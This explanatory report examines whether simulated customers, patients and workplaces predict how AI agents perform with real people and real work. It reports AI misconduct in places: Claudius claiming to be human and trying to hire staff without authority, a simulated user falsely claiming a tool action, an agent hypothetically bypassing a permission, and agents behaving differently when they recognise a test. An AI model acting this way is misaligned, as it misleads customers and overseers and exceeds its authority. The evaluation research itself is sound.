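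Ndzomga's results also suggest that agents' ranks are easier to predict than their scores when the scaffold is new. He used agents' results on some of a benchmark's tasks to predict their results on all of them. For agents in scaffolds absent from the earlier data, the best method for each benchmark gave an average correlation of 0.92 between predicted and actual ranks. The predicted scores explained only 65% of the variance in actual scores, compared with 90% when the earlier data could include other agents in the same scaffold. Some agreement between predicted and actual results was inevitable because the selected tasks were part of the full benchmark.

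The choice of tasks alone can decide whether an agent passes. If an agent's success rate over all possible tasks of a certain kind is p, and a test contains N of them chosen at random, the standard deviation of its score from one test to another is:

√[p(1 − p)/N]

An agent that always solves the same 90% of tasks gets an identical score every time it repeats a test. But on fresh sets of 50 tasks, its score has a standard deviation of 4.2 points, and the agent would miss a pass mark of 85% on about one set in eight. With 500 tasks, the standard deviation is 1.3 points. Testing agents against a pass mark therefore requires more tasks than finding out which of two very different agents is better.

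Hardy and colleagues warn that their results apply to the models and scaffolds they studied, and that developers often build a scaffold alongside the benchmark it appears on. Most of their reliabilities are also for log-odds, which don't translate exactly into the percentages on a leaderboard. They add that a reliable benchmark can still be invalid.

Even a perfectly reliable ranking would apply only to tasks like those in the sample. With unlimited retail tasks in the style of τ-bench, we could determine which agent is best with simulated customers. But if those customers are easier to deal with than real ones, adding tasks will make the ranking look more certain without making it any more accurate for real customers.

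## Can simulated patients and customers stand in for real people?

A language model plays the customer in τ-bench and the patient in many medical tests. Researchers can check whether it is an adequate substitute for a person by giving a person the same role and keeping everything else unchanged. Two teams have done this with τ-bench. Medical researchers have tested conversational systems with simulated patients, with actors and, in one clinic, with real patients.

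### People in the customer's role

Seshadri and colleagues first changed only the simulated user. The agent, built on GPT-4o, attempted all 115 retail tasks three times with each of four models playing the customer. It succeeded on 67.0% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The last figure may be high because Sonnet 4.5 is a better role player or because it had seen the tasks during training, but the experiment doesn't show which.

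The researchers then replaced the simulated user with people on 18 of the tasks. To choose the tasks, they had GPT-4o play both agent and customer five times on each one, then picked three tasks at each possible success rate (0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%). With participants from the United States, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time.

The fair comparison for the 45.2% is the 50.0% success rate with simulated users on the same 18 tasks, so the overall gap was about five points. The 50.0% follows from how the tasks were selected, since it is the average of the six success rates. The 67.0% to 75.9% above is not comparable because the 18 tasks include a much larger share of hard ones.

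An overall average can hide larger errors that cancel out. Seshadri and colleagues measure these with a calibration error:

calibration error = Σ wᵢ × |hᵢ − sᵢ|

Here hᵢ is the agent's success rate with people on tasks of difficulty level i, sᵢ is its success rate with simulated users, and wᵢ is the share of attempts at that level. As an invented example, take three equally common levels:

| Tasks | Success with simulated users | Success with people | Gap |
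|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| Medium | 60% | 45% | 15 points |
| Hard | 10% | 35% | 25 points |
| Average | 53.3% | 53.3% | 16.7 points |

The two averages are identical, but the calibration error is 16.7 points. A shop that used the simulated results to decide which requests to give the agent would be badly misled.

The real calibration error for US participants was 15.1 points. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed with the simulated user, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%.

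The selection method probably explains part of the gap on the hardest tasks. An agent that succeeds on a task one time in five has about a one-in-three chance of failing five times in a row, so the agent would have succeeded on some of these tasks if the researchers had run the simulation again. The selection method can't easily explain the gap at 60%, because that level is close to the agent's average on the whole benchmark. But there were only three tasks at each level, so one unusual task could account for much of the difference.

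### Differences between groups of people

The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with White participants who mostly spoke Standard American English and 39.4% with Black participants who mostly spoke African American Vernacular English. Among those aged 55 or over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second comes from only 22 people. The overall difference remained after Seshadri and colleagues adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. They recruited by race and dialect together, so they can't separate the effect of dialect from the effects of other differences between the groups.

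Simulated users were also less accurate for the second group, with a calibration error of 20.3 points compared with 11.7. A retailer that tested only with simulated customers would not have known that the agent served some customers less well. Among younger participants, success rates in India, Kenya and Nigeria ranged from 43.5% to 46.2%, with no statistically significant differences between countries.

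Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users, matched for difficulty. They judged the user alone to be at fault in 62.2% of the conversations with people and 40.0% of those with simulated users. They take this as a sign that people bring ambiguity and misunderstanding that simulators lack.

Some of the human errors may come from the role play itself. In one task, the customer's card has $1,131 left and the order costs more than $1,160. The participant must ask to split the payment, then to cancel the most expensive item, then to switch everything to cheaper versions, and finally to cancel the order, stopping as soon as one option works. A participant can lose track of these instructions. A real customer might explain her wishes badly, but she would have no instructions to follow, so the success rate may be lower with recruited participants than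 with real customers.

### How simulated customers behave

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, ran a larger comparison between 31 simulators and 451 people in the United States. The people played the customer in all 165 retail and airline tasks, with three people for each task. The agent was built on GPT-5.2. The researchers used a language model to screen the conversations and kept only those in which the participant had followed the role well enough, which should have removed some of the errors that role play introduces.

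In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" and later said he wasn't sure which order it was. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave its details in full sentences, named the order, specified the refund method and thanked the agent. The conversation took eight turns with the human and three with GPT-4o.

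This contrast was typical. About 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. Polite words appeared in 15.3% of people's messages and 49.0% of GPT-4o's. People and GPT-4o also reacted differently to the agent's mistakes. When the agent opened the wrong flight booking, one participant only repeated that it was the wrong reservation, whereas GPT-4o apologised, asked for help and suggested another way to proceed.

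Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators put agents in an "easy mode". The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators, and it scored higher with most of the general-purpose models than with people. It scored lower with four models trained specifically to imitate users or other people, but they attribute this to the models' trouble following complicated instructions rather than to greater realism.

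The best simulators came much closer to people on success rates than on behaviour. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o matched people's success rates almost as well as another group of people did, with a calibration error of 0.096 compared with 0.081 between groups of people. But on similarity in communication style, where 100 is a perfect match, GPT-4o scored 31.5 and the groups of people scored 87.4.

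Even a perfect simulator would have a calibration error above zero, because success rates vary by chance and the formula counts every gap as positive. The error between groups of people is therefore a useful baseline. With a baseline of 8 points, a simulator's error of 10 points is good, although it might look poor on its own.

A simulator that produces the right success rate for one agent through unrealistic conversations may not do so for another. For example, a new agent might handle long, polite messages well but misunderstand two-word replies. Its score with GPT-4o as the customer might then stay high while its score with people fell.

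Neither study shows whether simulated customers would favor the same agent as real people if a shop were choosing between two, because people talked to only one agent in each study. Even if both favored the same agent, a pass mark set with simulated customers could be too easy.

### Customers' opinions and the automatic score

Participants in the study by Zhou and colleagues also said whether the agent had completed their task. They thought it had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench's program marked as failures, and that it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those the program marked as successes. The automatic score was weakly associated with participants' judgements of task success (a Cramér's V of 0.168, on a scale from 0 to 1). Zhou and colleagues call the score "orthogonal" to people's judgements of quality, which is a slight overstatement for task success.

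When the participants disagreed with the program, either could have been wrong. τ-bench has known scoring faults, and a satisfied customer may not notice that a refund went to the wrong card. A shop needs both the program's score and the customer's opinion, because a customer who wrongly believes the agent failed may still call to complain.

A language model's ratings were a poor substitute for people's. When GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations, its average score for how human the agent seemed was higher than people's by 55% of the length of the scale. Its ratings of task success were slightly lower than theirs.

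### Obedience and realism

A simulated customer can also depart from its instructions. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) measures how often this happens. Seven models played the user in 375 tasks from the τ-bench family, with GPT-5.5 always as the agent. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote several criteria for each task based on the simulated user's private instructions, then checked whether each conversation met them. A simulator's score is the share of conversations in which it met every criterion that applied.

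The agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% depending on which model played the user. In 24.4% of successful conversations, the simulated user broke its instructions at least once. Most often it gave information before the agent asked for it, as when a simulated telecoms customer opened with his name and phone number. This barely changed the agent's success rate, but in successful conversations the agent made about one fewer tool call on average, so it passed a test that required less investigation than the designers intended.

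Other breaches did affect the result. When a simulated user abandoned its goal or accepted an outcome that its instructions ruled out, the agent's success rate fell by an average of 51.5 percentage points. One model also said it was switching off a phone's aeroplane mode without using the tool to do so.

Jain and Sandhu state that they measure obedience, not realism. The two sometimes coincide, since people in the study by Zhou and colleagues also tended to reveal information more gradually than simulators did. But real customers may misremember a date or give up early, and a simulated customer who did the same without instructions would lose marks. A high score therefore indicates that the test ran as its designers planned, but not that the plan reflected how real customers behave.

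The automatic checking can also miss errors. Tool records showed that the simulated user had skipped a required action in 54 telecoms conversations, but the grading model marked 23 of them as meeting every criterion.

### Attempts to make simulated people more realistic

Telling a simulator to behave more like a person can bring it closer to some groups of people and further from others. When Seshadri and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to be less polite, the calibration error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and 6.2 points for Indian participants, but rose by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated user a typical name and a home city improved the match with Indian participants by 7.9 points and worsened the match with Kenyan participants by 8.6. These results come from 18 tasks, so chance may explain some of the changes.

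Zhou and colleagues used the differences they had found to write more detailed instructions for GPT-5-mini, telling it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of its messages with polite words fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and the calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29. The experiment was small, and better instructions might work, but the results show that correcting one habit doesn't necessarily correct the others.

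In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) tried to imitate particular people. Forty participants each completed two shopping tasks with Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. The researchers then gave a language model a description of each participant and had this "digital twin" repeat the tasks. The twins matched the participants' decisions on whether to buy anything with an F1 score of 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match, but only about 2% chose the same product.

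An F1 score of 0.9 doesn't necessarily show that the twins can tell who will buy. If buying counts as the positive outcome and 82% of participants bought something, a twin that always bought would also score 0.9. The 2% figure may come from too strict a test, since a person who repeated the task a week later might also choose a different product. A company doesn't need an exact copy of each shopper to learn whether shoppers in general find the assistant helpful, but it would need much better copies than these to predict what they will buy.

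*VeriSim* (2026) gives simulated patients the kinds of communication problems that doctors encounter. Human evaluators rated the resulting conversations an average of 4.05 out of 5 for realism. These ratings are weaker evidence than a comparison of success rates, because a conversation can seem realistic even if real patients would have led the agent to a different diagnosis.

### Patients played by language models

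*AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2024) describes an early simulated clinic made up of four language models. The patient model is given the symptoms and history, and a measurement model supplies test results on request. The doctor model, which is the one being tested, has up to 20 exchanges with the other two before it must give a diagnosis. A moderator model then compares the diagnosis with the correct answer. Many of the cases come from questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination.

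When GPT-4 played the doctor, its accuracy was 52% with GPT-4 as the patient, 48% with GPT-3.5 and 46% with Mixtral. With roughly 215 cases, chance alone could produce differences of that size. Limiting the doctor to ten exchanges had a much larger effect, reducing accuracy to 25%.

The researchers also tried to create difficult patients, for example by instructing the patient model to distrust the doctor because of the doctor's gender. GPT-4 openly refused to follow such instructions in 25 of 215 conversations. Developers train general-purpose models to avoid expressing prejudice, which makes it harder for them to simulate prejudiced patients.

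Tests with simulated patients don't always favour AI systems. In *MentalHospital* (2026), a simulated psychiatric setting, medical trainees outscored the strongest medical model by an average of 27 percentage points on objective measures of clinical competence, and experienced clinicians outscored it by 37. However, the best models scored higher than the experienced clinicians on expressed empathy.

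### Patients played by actors

Google's researchers used actors to examine AMIE, a conversational system they had trained partly on dialogues with simulated patients. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial modelled on the OSCE, with 159 scenarios. For each scenario, an actor had a text conversation with AMIE and another with one of 20 primary care physicians, in random order and without knowing which was which. Specialist physicians rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors rated it higher on 25 of 26.

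This is much stronger evidence than a score with simulated patients, because people played the patients and judged the results. But the physicians weren't used to consulting by text, which may have put them at a disadvantage. Tu and colleagues also gave AMIE the transcripts of the physicians' conversations, and it diagnosed those cases about as accurately as it did from its own conversations. AMIE's advantage in diagnosis therefore seems to have come from interpreting the answers better rather than from asking better questions.

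*Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* extended the format to three visits, at least a day apart. In *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 15 actors played patients in 100 scenarios over video calls. The evaluators rated AMIE as at least equal to physicians in history-taking, diagnosis, management and physical examination, but the actors preferred the physicians for building rapport.

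Nagda and colleagues used simulated patients during development and kept the actors for the final examination. Since the simulated patients had no bodies, written stage directions described their movements, such as pressing the abdomen and wincing. Actors can perform these movements, but the researchers still had to distinguish signs that an actor can imitate, such as changes in movement or behaviour, from those that nobody can enact.

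Actors also have less at stake than patients. In *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), online participants acted out health conversations with widely used chatbots, and the paper warns that their emotional responses may have been weaker than in real use. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) compares simulated patients with actors because privacy rules make conversations with real patients hard to obtain. A simulator that passed this comparison could still share the actors' shortcomings.

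### The same scenarios with both kinds of patient

*Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues, October 2026) reports a trial that compared two agents with both simulated and human-played patients, which the τ-bench studies did not do. The researchers trained a small Gemini model on thousands of simulated psychiatric interviews and tested it against the untrained version. In each of 60 scenarios, one of 32 psychiatrists played the same patient for both models without knowing which was which, and other psychiatrists graded the transcripts. The trained model scored higher in 46 of the 60 pairs.

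The researchers then replaced the people one role at a time. A language model first graded the same transcripts, then graded new conversations in which another language model played the patient. The researchers measured the trained model's advantage as the average difference between its scores and those of the model it was compared with, divided by the standard deviation of that difference across scenarios.

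| Patient | Grader | Trained model's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrist | Psychiatrist | 0.71 |
| Psychiatrist | Language model | 1.48 |
| Language model | Language model | 2.11 |

The trained model scored higher in all three versions, so a developer who had used only simulation would have chosen the same model. But its apparent advantage was about three times as large in the full simulation. Part of the increase may reflect more consistent grading, because this measure grows when scores vary less between scenarios, and only one psychiatrist graded each transcript. More consistent grading can't explain all of it, though. With the language model as grader throughout, replacing the human-played patients with simulated ones raised the average difference itself from 0.21 to 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1.

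Interviews with the simulated patients were also much shorter. The trained model took a median of 16 turns with them and 60 with the psychiatrists. Both the simulated patients and the psychiatrists were supposed to withhold important facts until the model had established rapport and asked the right questions. The chat interfaces differed, so the simulated patients may not be the only cause of the shorter interviews.

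The simulation did not help identify the scenarios in which training made the most difference. The trained model's advantage in full simulation correlated at 0.09 with its advantage with psychiatrists (95% interval −0.17 to 0.35). Random error must have weakened this correlation, since each model met the human-played patient only once per scenario. Even when psychiatrists and the language model graded the same transcripts, their estimates of the advantage correlated at only 0.40.

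The trial offers limited evidence about choosing between agents, for two reasons. The trained model had learned in this simulator, with rewards from the same family of models that later graded it, so it may have picked up habits that suited both the simulator and the graders. The two models also differed greatly in ability, which made them easier to rank than two leading agents would be.

The psychiatrists were also playing patients, and Schmidgall and colleagues acknowledge that the psychiatrists may have presented symptoms in an overly structured, textbook way. The researchers used psychiatrists to avoid exposing patients to an untested system. They don't consider the system ready to work without supervision. It recommended comprehensive and appropriate treatment in only 46.7% of the interviews with psychiatrists.

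### AMIE with real patients

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), a version of AMIE talked with 100 patients of a primary care clinic in Boston between April and November 2025, up to five days before their urgent-care appointments. A physician watched every conversation live and could stop it for safety reasons, but never had to. The patient's own clinician received the transcript afterwards.

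Eight weeks after each appointment, researchers looked up the final diagnosis of the 98 patients who had attended. AMIE had listed that diagnosis among its possibilities for 88 patients (90%) and ranked it first for 55 (56%). These figures may somewhat overstate AMIE's accuracy, because in 52 cases no test had confirmed the diagnosis, and many of the clinicians had read AMIE's suggestions before making their own diagnoses.

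Physicians who didn't know the source of each plan found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinicians in the quality of diagnoses or the safety and appropriateness of treatment plans. They rated the clinicians' plans more practical and more cost-effective.

AMIE had beaten physicians on nearly every measure with actors, but comparing that result with these doesn't establish that real patients are harder. The clinic used a different version of AMIE. Its clinicians also had an advantage over the physicians in the earlier trial, because they met the patient after AMIE did and could usually consult its transcript. A direct test would have the same system and the same physicians see both actors and real patients under the same conditions.

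The clinic did reveal problems that a script is unlikely to include. Two patients had booked with one complaint but wanted to discuss pregnancy or mental health instead, so the researchers had to exclude them. Five could not finish because the system failed. Halfway through the study, AMIE became so slow that the researchers switched it to a smaller model.

Even these patients weren't typical of the clinic. The study accepted only those with a single complaint, English as their primary language and a computer or other device besides a phone. People over 60 made more than half of the clinic's urgent-care visits during the study, but about half of the participants were under 50. The results are evidence about AMIE with supervised patients who were willing and able to type. That is still closer to its intended work than any test with actors.

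### The case for simulated people

Despite these results, simulated users are still cheap and fast. One of the models that followed instructions better in Jain and Sandhu's tests cost less than two cents per conversation, so playing the user in all 375 tasks would cost about $7. Sun and colleagues point out that a traditional user study takes weeks of planning, recruitment and analysis, while companies may change their assistants every week. Developers can't recruit 451 people each time they need to check whether a change broke something.

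Simulated patients also make it possible to test dangerous situations, since nobody could ethically arrange for hundreds of suicidal patients to test an unproven system. Schmidgall and colleagues wrote 256 scenarios in which simulated psychiatric patients concealed a crisis, invented symptoms or pressed the agent to break its rules. The untrained model failed to recommend sufficiently urgent care in 30.5% of them and the trained model in 12.9%.

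Zhou and colleagues document many of the simulators' faults but still recommend them for broad comparisons. They suggest that people then repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain, and that researchers report whether the ranking of agents stays the same. Both τ-bench studies lack this evidence, and collecting it would cost a fraction of what it would cost to run every task with people.

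If simulated customers are generally easier to deal with than people, an agent that fails with them is probably not ready for real work, and one that succeeds still needs to be tested with people. But a developer should read the failed conversations before rejecting the agent, because in the sample that Seshadri and colleagues examined, the simulated customer alone caused two in five of the failures.

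## Do simulator scores predict how agents do in real work?

Besides simulated customers, a simulated workplace has invented stock, invented colleagues and a limited list of things that can go wrong. The cleanest way to validate the whole simulation would be to give one agent the same jobs in the simulator and at work, with the same tools and scoring. Companies that test agents have usually changed several of these at once. Their results are still some evidence of how well simulator scores predict performance at work, if we track what stayed the same in each comparison.

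### A simulated shop and real ones

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has had agents run vending-machine businesses both in a simulator and in reality. In the simulator, Vending-Bench 2, an agent runs the business for a simulated year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent manages stock, sets prices, negotiates with suppliers and pays daily fees. Some suppliers act against its interests, and some deliveries are late. A model's headline score is its average over five such years.

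In 2025 Andon Labs and Anthropic opened a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, partly to see how performance in the original Vending-Bench carried over to the physical world. Claudius, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 3.7, ran the shop, which consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and a payment tablet. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that Claudius lost money, let staff talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and at one point claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

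The second phase went much better. Claudius ran on newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It could look up what each item had cost, compare suppliers in a web browser and keep records of its customers. It had instructions to check prices and delivery times before making an offer, which Anthropic considers one of the most effective changes. The business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks became rare.

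However, Anthropic kept changing the model, tools and instructions throughout, and staff had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for discounts. We therefore can't tell how much of the improvement came from a better model, which is what someone comparing models on Vending-Bench would want to know.

| | Vending-Bench 2 | Project Vend, second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Business | Vending machine | Small office shops |
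| Customers | Simulated | Anthropic staff, later also journalists |
| Time | A simulated year, run five times | Several months, once |
| Model | One throughout each run | Changed during the trial |
| Human help | None | Staff stocked shelves and corrected some mistakes |

Many of the remaining failures began when a person said something unexpected. An engineer proposed a contract that would fix the price of onions to be bought in January. Claudius and a second agent acting as its chief executive were ready to go ahead until another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security officer for less than California's minimum wage, though it had no authority to hire anyone. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that *Wall Street Journal* journalists, invited by Anthropic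 to test the system, got a machine to give away its entire stock.

A simulator could include any of these situations if its designers thought of them, but few would think of onion futures. Anthropic concludes that simulations "only get you so far". The shops may also have been harder to run than ordinary ones, because many customers were AI experts who enjoyed trying to trick the shopkeeper.

Andon Labs later removed most of the human help. In its *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents think up their own businesses and compete to make the largest profit with real money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three leading models each started five businesses on 30 November 2026, with $1,000 per business. After 77 hours, all 15 businesses had lost money. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with an average loss of $89 and no sales.

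This test was not a valid measure of business skill, even though it used real money. Apart from any fixed fees, an agent that left its $1,000 in the bank would have beaten all three models, much as an agent that sent empty replies outscored GPT-4o on τ-bench's airline tasks. One business, Santa Picked Up, made four sales and lost $177, while another, Exhibit Volume, made none and lost $18. Exhibit Volume ranks higher on profit after three days, although only Santa Picked Up had found customers. A person starting a business would probably have lost money in those three days too.

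### Freelance projects judged by people

Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* uses real commissions but does not involve the client. It covers 240 self-contained freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, data analysis and video animation, which represent over 6,000 hours of professional work. The index is a practical examination because the agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its finished work with a professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work at least as good.

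The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out less than eight months earlier. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* puts Fable 5 at 16.1%, a difference of less than one project. Fable 5's 15.8% is 38 of 240 projects. If the 240 projects were a random sample of freelance work, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 11% to 21%.

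The rise came only partly from better models. The newer agents also had stronger scaffolds, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised drafts until it accepted them or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per token.

The center also tried to replace its human evaluators with an agent that opens both pieces of work in the proper applications and decides whether a client would accept the AI's version. The researchers adjusted the strictness of this automatic judge until its overall acceptance rate on four older models matched the human one. Then they had it judge work by two models they had not used for the adjustment.

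| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the automatic judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older models combined | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

This comparison is cleaner than the one between the two kinds of shop, because the work was the same and only the judge changed. The automatic judge ranked the models much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, though there were only a handful of models. But it overstated the newer models' success rates by a factor of two to three. Checking the judge against human judgments of last year's agents would not have revealed this problem.

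One project shows how such an error can arise. The client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and untextured. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and today's agents are weak at operating 3D software.

The index also leaves out part of the job. A freelancer can usually ask the client what a vague sentence means and revise the work after hearing complaints. The index may therefore underrate agents that would do well with such feedback and overrate those that annoy clients with needless questions.

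### Research tasks inside OpenAI

Some evidence comes from the ordinary work of AI companies, where employees hand real tasks to agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents finished tasks that researchers had delegated to them without any human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these rates:

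| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models.

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate. Suppose a company delegates only these two kinds of task. If the easier kind makes up 30% of them, the overall success rate is 41%. If researchers notice what agents are good at and raise that share to 50%, the rate rises to 52%, although the agents are no better. A simulator avoids this problem because its tasks stay the same.

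Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the OpenAI data to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do at work. He compares time horizons, a measure that METR popularised. An agent's 80% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes 80% of the time. For the same models, he finds that the horizon implied by benchmark scores is 33 times as long as in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as in Google's. He estimates the benchmark horizons by converting scores on a general index of AI capability into METR's measure.

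A ratio of 33 is easier to interpret as a difference in success rates. Time-horizon estimates usually assume that the log-odds of success fall by the same amount each time a task doubles in length. Under that assumption, OpenAI's October figures of 46% and 35% imply a fall of 0.46 per doubling. Taking the middle of each time band on a logarithmic scale, the agents would have a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. If the benchmark horizon is 33 times as long as the horizon on real work, the same curve implies that agents succeed on roughly 30% of the real tasks for which benchmarks would predict 80%.

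That is still a large gap, but "33 times" makes it sound larger. Because success falls so slowly as tasks get longer, small changes in the success rates move the horizon a lot. If both of OpenAI's October rates had been ten percentage points higher, the 80% horizon would have risen from 16 minutes to 28. This calculation is rough because it uses only two data points.

The gap also doesn't necessarily mean that agents are worse at real tasks of equal difficulty. Some delegated tasks may be impossible, as Naam's critics have objected. If 15% were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. The time a task takes people may also be a poor measure of its difficulty. On the Remote Labor Index, agents' success rate did not fall as that time rose. Current agents fail at transcribing music, which a skilled professional can do quickly, but they finish in minutes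 some digital art that would take a person hours.

METR has also begun to test work that software can't easily check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports its latest results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the new tasks. In one, models designed tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In the other, models were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. OpenAI's researchers also criticised their agents' research judgement, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). A high score on automatically checked tasks is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent will do work that requires deciding what is worth doing.

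### Developers who work with AI

METR has also run controlled trials in which software developers worked on their own open-source projects. The developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The researchers then compared how long the two sets of tasks took.

| Trial | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
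| February to June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, ten developers from the first trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The first trial found that AI slowed developers down. The later results suggest a speedup, but both confidence intervals include zero, and METR (2026) considers the data unreliable. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% held back some tasks for this reason, and one developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Developers who ran several agents at once had trouble reporting how long each task took. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger than its estimates, because developers held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most.

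Even a perfect trial of this kind would not directly validate a test of an agent working alone, because the candidate is different. The trial measures a person with an AI tool, and the person chooses when to use it, corrects its mistakes and takes over when it fails. A simple model shows how loosely the two results can be connected. Suppose a developer always tries the agent first and does the task by hand if the agent fails. The expected time is:

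expected time with AI = c + (1 − p) × T

An agent saves time only if its chance of success, p, is greater than c/T, where c is the time needed to instruct the agent and check its work, and T is the time the task takes by hand.

An agent might succeed 40% of the time at a task that takes a developer an hour, with the developer doing the task by hand when the agent fails. If instructing the agent and checking its work take ten minutes, the expected time is 46 minutes, a saving of 23%. If they take half an hour, the expected time is 66 minutes, and the developer is 10% slower. The agent would score 40% in a simulator in both cases, so the slowdown in the first trial doesn't refute the high benchmark scores of early 2025, and a speed-up now wouldn't confirm today's scores.

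A productivity trial can also hide errors that would matter if the agent worked alone. If developers catch every harmful mistake before it reaches users, the trial measures only the time they spent on those mistakes. METR's study of code that passes tests but that maintainers would reject is a more direct check on a coding benchmark, because experts judged work the agents had produced alone.

### What simulators leave out

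Simulators usually lack many features of real work, any of which could lower an agent's success rate. Some omissions are deliberate. For example, τ-bench's designers removed ambiguity so that software could score the result. Real requests are often unclear, and part of the job is finding out what the person wants or deciding that the request is a bad idea. A simulator can include unclear goals, but then its designers need another way to score the agent.

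Other people also change things while an agent is working. In τ-bench, the order database changes only when the agent changes it. In a real shop, a colleague might refund Mei Davis's water bottle while the agent is still talking to her, leaving the agent with out-of-date information. A manager might also interrupt with something more urgent, so the agent has to return to Davis an hour later and remember what she had agreed to.

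Test designers normally give the agent every permission it needs. Employees often lack a password or need someone's approval, and the right response may be to stop and ask. An automatic check of the final state would give an agent no credit for stopping to ask, because the work remains unfinished. It might even reward an agent that found a way around the restriction.

Simulators handle long tasks better, since Vending-Bench 2 covers a simulated year. But a real workplace can still expose memory lapses with serious consequences. Andon Labs has put an agent called Luna in charge of a San Francisco store with human staff. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote and had to be reminded of it before the dismissal.

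Mistakes in a simulator lose no real money, and an average score can hide the worst ones. Suppose an agent earns $5,000 in each of four simulated years and loses $10,000 in the fifth. Its average is a profit of $2,000 a year. An owner with $5,000 in savings would still be taking a one-in-five chance of bankruptcy, with no later profits to make up for the loss.

To find out which of these features matter, researchers would have to add them one at a time. Vending-Bench 2 introduced difficult suppliers and delivery problems together, so comparing its scores with the original's can't separate their effects. Aggarwal and colleagues changed only screenshot speed, and Seshadri and colleagues changed only the simulated users, so their experiments come closer to this design.

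The same method would work for a missing permission or an interruption. With six features, a developer would need seven versions of each task to test each feature separately against the plain version, or 64 to test all the combinations. Some combinations are worth testing, since an interruption may do much more harm to a five-hour task than to a five-minute one.

The developer would also need to know how common each feature is in real work. If a missing permission lowers success by 40 percentage points but affects only one task in 20, it lowers the overall rate by two points. A feature that lowers success by ten points on every task has five times that effect on the overall rate.

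### When an agent recognises a test

Even a simulator that reproduces a workplace in detail could give a misleading score if the agent recognises that it is being tested (researchers call this evaluation awareness) and behaves differently. Examinations of people can have the same problem. Rethans and colleagues found that Dutch general practitioners were more thorough in an examination than with unannounced standardised patients, although extra time may explain part of the difference.

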